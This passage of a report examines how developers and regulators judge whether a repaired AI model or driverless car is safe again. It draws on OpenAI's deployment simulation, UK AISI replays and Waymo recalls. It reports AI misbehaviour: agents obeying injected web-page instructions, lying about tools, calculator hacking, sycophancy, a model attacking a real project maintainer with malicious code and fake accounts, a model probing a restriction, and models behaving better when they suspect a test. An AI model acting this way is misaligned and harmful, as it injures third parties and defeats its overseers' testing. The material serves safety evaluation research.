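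| A web page the agent happens to read | Yes | 0 of 300 | 2 of 300 | 9 of 300 |
| A web page the agent happens to read | No | 0 of 300 | 1 of 300 | 12 of 300 |

The original incident belongs in the cell with 900 runs, which the company tested most. The results from that cell alone suggest an excellent repair, with a failure rate probably below 1 in 300. But the agent failed 28 times in the other cells, and 24 of those failures came late in the run. It seems to have learned not to publish when a task's documents tell it to, but it still seems to lose track of its instructions over time. In the worst cell, it took an irreversible action in 4% of runs because a random web page told it to.

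The company could produce training examples for the weak cells, retrain the agent and rerun the whole map to check whether any other cell had got worse. Hollander says the new tests must use scenarios that were not in the training. They also need a judge separate from the monitor that will protect the system in service, because otherwise any failure the monitor can't recognise would count as a pass.

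A full map gets large quickly. Three sources, three types of conflict, two kinds of action and three positions make 54 cells. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 runs without a failure per cell, or 16,146 altogether. Adding one more feature with four possible values raises this to nearly 65,000. Runs in the late cells take the longest, and in this example those cells also contain most of the failures. A developer would probably have to test some cells with fewer runs and explain why.

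The map also contains only what somebody thought to put in it. Before 2026, few people would have included whether an agent can find notes left by other agents. In a later post, The Foretellix CTO Blog recommends that the developer add features and checks to the map after every new failure, and record untested areas as a remaining risk. Hollander says this recommendation is based on an analogy with chips and cars, and he offers no results from using it to repair a language model.

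Hollander also admits that the method does not handle a model that works out how to defeat the tests. It suits a model that mostly means well but makes mistakes about instructions and limits. Hollander likens defending against an advanced, already misaligned model to a security problem and calls it extremely hard, because the model may cheat wherever cheating helps. As a partial warning, developers could track the share of violations that each new model announces on the same mix of scenarios. If that share fell, they would have less reason to trust a clean map.

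## How well can simulated use predict a repaired model's failure rate?

A developer can test situations that nobody thought to put on a coverage map by taking test cases from what people have asked a model to do. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for this called Deployment Simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They tested it on new models, but before anyone relies on a patched model, a developer could use the same steps to estimate how often it will fail.

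### Replaying ordinary conversations

The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the developer's list. The developer adds any that matter, settles the instructions that an AI grader will use to recognise each kind, and uses the rate at which each occurs in the new replies as its forecast. If the developer releases the model, it runs the same graders on real conversations to see how close the forecast was.

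OpenAI could have assessed a corrected version of the April 2025 GPT-4o update by having it reply to a sample of ordinary conversations and counting the sycophantic replies. It could also have run the faulty version on the same conversations. Because the faulty version had been in service for a few days, OpenAI could have measured its real rate of sycophancy and compared that with the simulated rate. If the two rates were far apart, OpenAI would have had little reason to trust the simulated rate for the corrected version.

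The method has the patched model write only one reply per conversation, so it can miss a failure that develops over many turns. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating more turns, but their experiments were preliminary. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model. If the old model had flattered someone for ten turns, the patched model would have to continue from there, and it might behave differently in a conversation it had handled from the start.

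### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. They improved the simulation after the model's release but finalized the forecasts before looking at the real results. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

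OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast of a failure rate was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. That is accurate enough to distinguish a patch that cut failures tenfold from one that did nothing, but not to confirm a reduction of a third.

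OpenAI already had another way to predict such changes, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Like tests built from an incident, these prompts come from known failures. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on disallowed content, in cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. Every model had scored zero on those prompts, so the scores could not be used to predict a rise or fall.

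But a developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, predictions from simulation were correct 20 times and predictions from the difficult prompts were correct 16 times.

Simulation was also no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on the accuracy measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen beforehand. For a patched model, assuming the previous rate means assuming that the patch did nothing. Simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. It may therefore be more useful for predicting the failure that a patch targets, which should change a lot, than for predicting small side effects.

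A few of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how much the accuracy varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. If GPT-5.4 had been a patch for this behavior, the simulation would have predicted an 85% reduction, even though the real rate more than tripled.

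Williams and colleagues think this error arose mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real service closely enough. They separated the sources of error by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation. They calculate that without error from the simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. They suspect the problem was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed. They also corrected two mistakes in their analysis after seeing the results, and both made their method look less good by comparison.

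### How rare a failure can it find?

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited roughly 700,000 real conversations with the model and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. In that many conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. Williams and colleagues therefore set their detection threshold at about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000.

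By the rule of three, 700,000 clean conversations would rule out a rate about seven times lower. But the auditor would have to recognise a failure from a single example, which is much harder when nobody knows what the failure looks like.

The threshold is higher for smaller samples. With 200,000 conversations, about the number Williams and colleagues had from GPT-5.2, it would rise to 0.01%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 20 million conversations.

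There is little evidence that the audit detects every kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times. OpenAI knew of only one new kind in these releases, calculator hacking. The audit would have found it before GPT-5.1 came out, but calculator hacking was fairly common, and the audit might miss a subtler failure however often it appeared.

For failures that already have a grader, OpenAI puts the practical limit of simulated use at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen about 5,000 times a day in a service that gives a billion replies a day.

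### Where simulated use differs from real use

Williams and colleagues left out much of OpenAI's traffic. They used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats and traffic from employees, large business customers, the coding tool Codex, and outside programs that use the models directly. They also excluded conversations with attached files because their software couldn't process them. The forecasts are therefore mostly about everyday ChatGPT use. They would be little help in predicting the failure rate of a repaired file agent, because most of its failures would occur in the kinds of traffic the study excluded.

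Usage also changes over time. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of the variation. A drop in failures in the week after a patch may therefore only reflect a different mix of requests. Simulation can help because the old and patched versions can respond to the same conversations.

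It can't remove the problem altogether, because the conversations come from the past. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent ones, but if a model has been out of service for two months, its most recent conversations are two months old. People may also use it differently when it returns. For example, after a well-known failure, some will probably try to make it happen again.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next action depends on what their tools return, and a developer often can't rebuild the original environment. If the developer lets an untested agent act on live systems, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict.

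OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools. Its researchers took about 120,000 coding sessions in which employees had used GPT-5.4 and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services. A third model then judged pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, to identify the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

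The original session helps less, however, when the new agent acts differently from the old one, as a patch is meant to make it do. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour looking for a way past a restriction. In a simulation, the model simulating the tools would have to make up the restriction's response to each attempt, and could accidentally determine whether the agent got out.

Outside researchers don't have a company's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. They had newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although the old conversations contained no examples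 of it. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

An outside auditor could therefore learn something useful about a repaired chatbot from WildChat, but WildChat would be a poor guide to a repaired agent. Sheahan and Carroll's errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the conversations contained no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

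### Models that recognise a test

Apollo discounted Astra's good results partly because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a patched model behaves well only when it suspects a test, a developer could run thousands of trials without seeing a failure and still learn very little about how the model will behave in service.

Real conversations contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues checked whether this made a difference by measuring evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

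| Measure | Real use | Deployment Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model, shown the conversation, classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how someone is overseeing or grading it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The range in the second row covers only tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends). The model never wrote such a thing in tests of ability, like maths problems. The detector in the first row mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

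On all three measures, simulation was much closer to real use than the traditional tests were, which is a good reason to include it when assessing a patched chatbot. But the second and third measures depend on what the model writes, so they would miss a model that recognised a test but didn't write that it had.

### Newer Claude models in the UK replays

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. It tried to slip malicious code into a real, unrelated software project, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in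 9 of 43 runs.

The institute later replayed the incident without internet access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code and let it continue while another model simulated the tools. In some replays they added up to 16 clarifications to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

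They also stopped the task and asked Mythos 5 about the attack directly. When the summary included enough clarifications, it usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person. Because this model gave the right answer and still attacked, a developer can't confirm a repair by asking the patched model what it ought to do.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models given the same starting point.

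All those replays came from one incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
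| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 could reflect a very successful repair, but the newer Claude models also considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not say whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

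Suppose, as an invented example, that a newer model still attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 99.5% of runs, its overall attack rate will be 0.3%, even though its behaviour outside tests hasn't improved. For a model that suspected a test in only 80% of runs, the same overall rate would mean that it attacked in no more than 1.5% of the others, which would be a large improvement.

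It is worth looking separately at the runs in which the model never mentioned that it might be in a test. But the model may suspect a test without writing that down, and the runs that raise no suspicion may also be the ones that least tempt it to misbehave.

Even a failure rate of zero may not be reassuring, depending on why the model held back. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would run into practical obstacles. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 with the same inclinations might therefore attack.

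A high rate can mislead too, since a model may attack only because it thinks the target is fake, as with Astra's 12% in the institute's hacking challenges. In 89% of runs of the simulated exercises, Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. But in July, Mythos 5 had also described the real maintainer as part of a simulation, often for poor reasons. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real.

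### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could take more of their sample from risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose all of a model's failures occur in 1% of its conversations, where it fails once in 1,000. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so a random sample of 100,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no failures. If the developer takes half the sample from the risky 1%, it should see about 50 failures. It can then estimate the overall rate by multiplying the failure rate in that half by 1%. This works only if the developer already knows roughly which conversations produce the failures.

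Another approach is to extrapolate from how close the model comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a request's elicitation probability, their term for the chance that a single response to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a dangerous request every time in a test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. The highest elicitation probability in a set of requests tends to rise as the set grows, and Jones and colleagues found that it often rises predictably.

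The forecast assumes that the natural logarithm of the highest probability, ignoring its minus sign, shrinks by a constant proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is 1 in a million among 100 requests and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000. The logarithms are 13.8 and 9.2, a fall of one third, so the forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase lowers the logarithm by a third of its current value.

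| Number of requests | Highest chance of failure on any one request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The actual method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test instead of using two points. A developer could do this before and after a patch and compare the two lines, even if neither version failed during testing.

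Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output from any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts that were too low, the more dangerous kind of error, occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is quicker to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer.

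The method assumes that the test requests come from the same mix as the requests in service, and that nobody adapts their requests to what has worked before. It also assumes that the rarest failures follow the same pattern as the ten highest failure probabilities in the test. A patched model could easily break that last assumption. If the patch blocks the common forms of a request but not an unusual one, all ten probabilities might be low, and the forecast would miss the failures that the unusual form causes.

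Later researchers have studied how to measure the probabilities used in such forecasts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering a model towards harmful replies so that they appear more often, then giving each one less weight to compensate. If steering makes a reply 10,000 times more likely, for example, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another estimation method and proposes using its results in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Both methods could make the measurements more accurate, but neither would correct a forecast based on the wrong mix of requests.

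## How do regulators judge a repair, for driverless cars and for AI models?

When an AI company forecasts a patched model's failure rate, it uses its own records, and usually no outside body has to accept the forecast before the model returns to service, whereas makers of driverless cars must report their crashes, and public agencies can investigate a repair or take the cars off the road. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, patched two faults in 2025 and 2026, and similar failures continued after both patches.

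### School buses before and after the update

Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo traced this to a software release of August 20, 2025. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted what others would do, so a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

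NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. It decided to issue a formal recall only on December 2. Waymo told NHTSA that the update had passed validation, but its recall report doesn't include the number of tests or the result needed to pass.

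The best public count of the violations that followed comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) cited 19 violations the district had documented by late November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that five of them came after November 5, when Waymo told the district the updates were in place. By mid-January the total was 24.

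| Period | Violations in Austin |
|---|---|
| Start of school in August to November 5 | 14 |
| November 5 to 20, with the update still reaching cars until November 17 | 5 |
| November 20 to mid-January | 5 |

The first period lasted about 11 weeks, so the cars committed roughly 1.3 violations a week. The last period lasted about eight weeks. If the schools were closed for three of those weeks, the cars committed five violations in five school weeks, or one a week. An unchanged fleet would have had about a 39% chance of committing five or fewer violations in that time, so these counts are hardly any evidence that the patch worked.

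They don't show that it failed, either. If Waymo's cars met twice as many stopped buses in December as in September, the failure rate per bus fell by more than half. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it had seen "material improvement" since the update, but the company gave no failure rate.

The same gap makes it hard to compare Waymo with human drivers. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, so Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of the total. That would be a good record if Waymo's cars made up 1% of the traffic that met stopped buses, but a bad one if they made up 0.1%. A police official pointed out that about 98% of people who received one violation did not receive a second, but this is hard to compare with Waymo's record because one person meets few school buses in a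 term, while cars running the same Waymo software meet them all over the city.

### A later violation with a different cause

Federal records confirm that the violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations, describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It happened on January 12, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the patch. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

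This account is preliminary, but the failure looks different from the one Waymo had patched. The car stopped and requested help from a remote assistant, who gave a wrong answer; it did not move because its software had judged that it was in the way. A replay of the September incidents without the remote assistants would not have revealed this failure. The school district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test in early December, and recorded two or three more violations afterwards.

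In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished the software update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has not published the total.

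Most of the incidents came after the patch, but that period was also longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before November 17. Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March 2026, so this estimate assumes that all the later incidents fell in the 15 weeks up to the start of March. If the weekly count had stayed the same, 15 out of every 24 incidents, or 63%, would have come after the patch. Because more than half did, the weekly count can't have fallen by more than 40%. The rate per bus may have fallen further if the fleet was meeting more buses, and the estimate would change if there were incidents after March that nobody cited.

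The months without citations are much better evidence of improvement. At a rate of one violation per school week, three weeks in a row without one would happen only 5% of the time. Something had probably changed by March, though Waymo didn't say in its statement whether it was the software, the remote assistants' procedures or how often the cars met school buses.

### What NHTSA can ask for

US recall rules don't require NHTSA to approve a remedy before a company uses it. The company reports the defect and describes the remedy, and the agency can investigate later and order further action if the remedy is inadequate. When Waymo recalled cars in 2026 for driving into flood water and had no permanent fix yet, NHTSA (2026) told the company to describe the remedy in an amended report.

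NHTSA's investigators can demand far more information than the recall form requires. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on December 3, asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, the exposure count missing from the Austin figures. It also requested every related test, the criteria Waymo had used to judge its results, every relevant software change since March 2020, and any steps the company had taken to return cars to the road after an incident. Failing to answer fully could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day.

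Outsiders could have used nearly the same list to judge OpenAI's return of its long-running model. But NHTSA asked its questions two weeks after the patched cars were all in service, and 11 months later it was still investigating whether the patch had worked. In the meantime, the school district had asked Waymo to stop driving when children travelled to and from school. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

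### Freeways closed, reopened and closed again

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation handled known closures.

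That repair lasted less than a month. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. They had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

The second repair was broader. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25, nine days after Waymo started installing the software and four days before it finished. Public rides resumed in stages from late July, starting in Phoenix.

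Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo cars then had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None involved a collision or injury. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an imminent hazard. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

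The incident counts before and after the June repair are similar, with 13 in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. But Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the first period and added Austin to its freeway service in September, so the second period may have included many more freeway miles. All 13 spring incidents also happened on just three days, presumably because several cars met the same closure. They are closer to three independent failures than to 13, which leaves very little data for judging the repair.

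All 11 autumn incidents happened on or after October 1. If Waymo didn't leave any earlier ones out of the recall, its cars drove on freeways for more than three months after the repair without entering a closed lane. A developer who tested for three months would have declared the problem solved. But the cars didn't carry the public on freeways during the first month, so the period included less freeway driving than its length suggests.

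By the end of November, Waymo had filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles and was still developing the remedy. It was testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, while its normal service continued on city streets. Neither Waymo nor the DMV had given a date for driverless cars to return to freeways.

### California's conditions for a return

Rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it bar the cars from freeways while leaving them on other roads. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that until then the department could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It had been reluctant to do so. When cars run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, blocked emergency responders in 2023, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Two months later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian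 20 feet, and the company never regained its permit to run without a human driver. A regulator that can restrict one kind of driving has less reason to wait for such a serious accident before acting.

To get a restriction lifted, a company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV will decide whether the cars can return to freeways. Waymo therefore has to convince somebody outside the company, which OpenAI did not have to do in July. But the DMV has not published a failure rate that Waymo must meet or a number of construction zones its cars must handle.

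California does set mileage requirements for new permits. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial service. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure would show only that failures happen less than about once in 17,000 miles. Waymo's cars almost certainly enter closed lanes less often than that, so the same requirement would not help check this repair.

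Counting construction closures would be a more useful test than counting miles, since most freeway miles contain no construction. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need 2,995 separate closures without a failure. Sending ten cars past the same cones would provide little more evidence than sending one. Some of the closures could be staged or simulated, if Waymo could show that its cars respond to them as they do to real ones.

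### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo's overall safety record is good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to Waymo's analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. That mileage is very close to the 275 million miles that driverless cars would need to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than the average US driver. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that figure in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, by applying the zero-failure formula to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

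Passing 275 million miles would not be enough to show that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the human rate, because the calculation assumes no deaths. The California State Assembly's paper mentions two fatalities in the crashes that driverless-car companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021. If both counted against Waymo, it would need about 580 million miles. Waymo also did most of its early driving on city streets, while the human rate covers every kind of road.

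The larger problem is that many versions of the software drove those miles. By the end of September 2025, Waymo had driven 61.5 million miles in California alone since 2023. Almost all of those miles came before the faulty August release was in wide use, so they couldn't have shown that it would make cars drive past school buses. That release was in service for less than three months. A fleet driving four million miles a week would need about 69 weeks on a single version to reach 275 million miles.

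The miles driven on earlier software are still somewhat informative if Waymo has good evidence that each change did no harm, but the August release shows that a change to one part of the software can cause a failure in another.

Injury crashes are much easier to study than fatal ones because there are more of them. At Kalra and Paddock's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 208 injuries over 270 million miles, compared with about three deaths. An 82% reduction would leave about 37 injuries, a drop far too large to be luck. If Waymo halved the death rate, the expected number of deaths would fall from three to one and a half, a drop nobody could tell from chance. A new version would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it is no worse than human drivers, which would take the same fleet about a week.

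Rates like these can also correct an alarming impression given by raw totals. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling.

But even a good overall injury rate is weak evidence that a particular repair worked. The 11 autumn incidents caused no injuries, so they did not affect Waymo's injury record. California acted before a car hit anyone, because cars were driving among construction workers. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), welcomed the order as firmer than regulators' earlier actions.

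### What the laws on AI models require

The main American state laws impose no equivalent of the DMV's freeway order on AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the incident's date, a short description, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers don't have to explain how they repaired the model or show that the repair worked.

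The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries caused by loss of control or by stolen model weights, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. GPT-4o's sycophancy would not have qualified. The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether it qualified probably depends on how one reads the deception clause.

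SB 53 could require a transparency report when a repaired model returns to service. A developer must publish one before or when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model, and the largest developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Heavy retraining might count as a substantial modification, but a new monitor or system prompt might not. Either way, the developer chooses the tests, and the state doesn't approve the result.

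New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting a critical incident to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own rules for restoring a model, but the audit might come months after the model was back in use. None of these rules requires a repaired model to pass a test or receive approval.

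The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, without undue delay. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. These powers resemble the DMV's, but the Act sets no standard for allowing a withdrawn model to return.

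The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closer. It asks developers to file a first report on an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and to send updates until the incident is resolved. If a developer finds that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. This second assessment is effectively a return-to-service decision. The developer makes it using criteria from its own safety framework, so if those criteria are vague, a vague assessment could satisfy the code.

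### Agreeing on the tests before the change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead authorise software changes to AI medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it first seeks permission to sell a device. The plan lists the intended changes, the data and methods for testing each one, the results each must achieve, and the risks involved. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure. If an update fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

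For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans and plan to retrain it every year. The plan could require each new version to miss no more strokes than the last on a set of scans that the company keeps out of training, with separate results for each scanner maker. If a new version falls short of that target, the company can't lower it to get the update to waiting customers sooner. NHTSA, by contrast, asked Waymo for its criteria after the patched cars were on the road.

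A chatbot or agent is harder to plan for because it has so many uses and can fail in ways that nobody listed. The FDA's plans also cover changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance, while an AI company usually learns what to repair from the incident itself. No plan written in early 2026 would have included a test for agents leaving one another messages on a package server. But a plan could have required running the old version alongside the new one, and it could have set how many full-length runs to complete, how many serious failures to allow, and who outside the project must agree before the model returns, because none of these depends on the particular failure.
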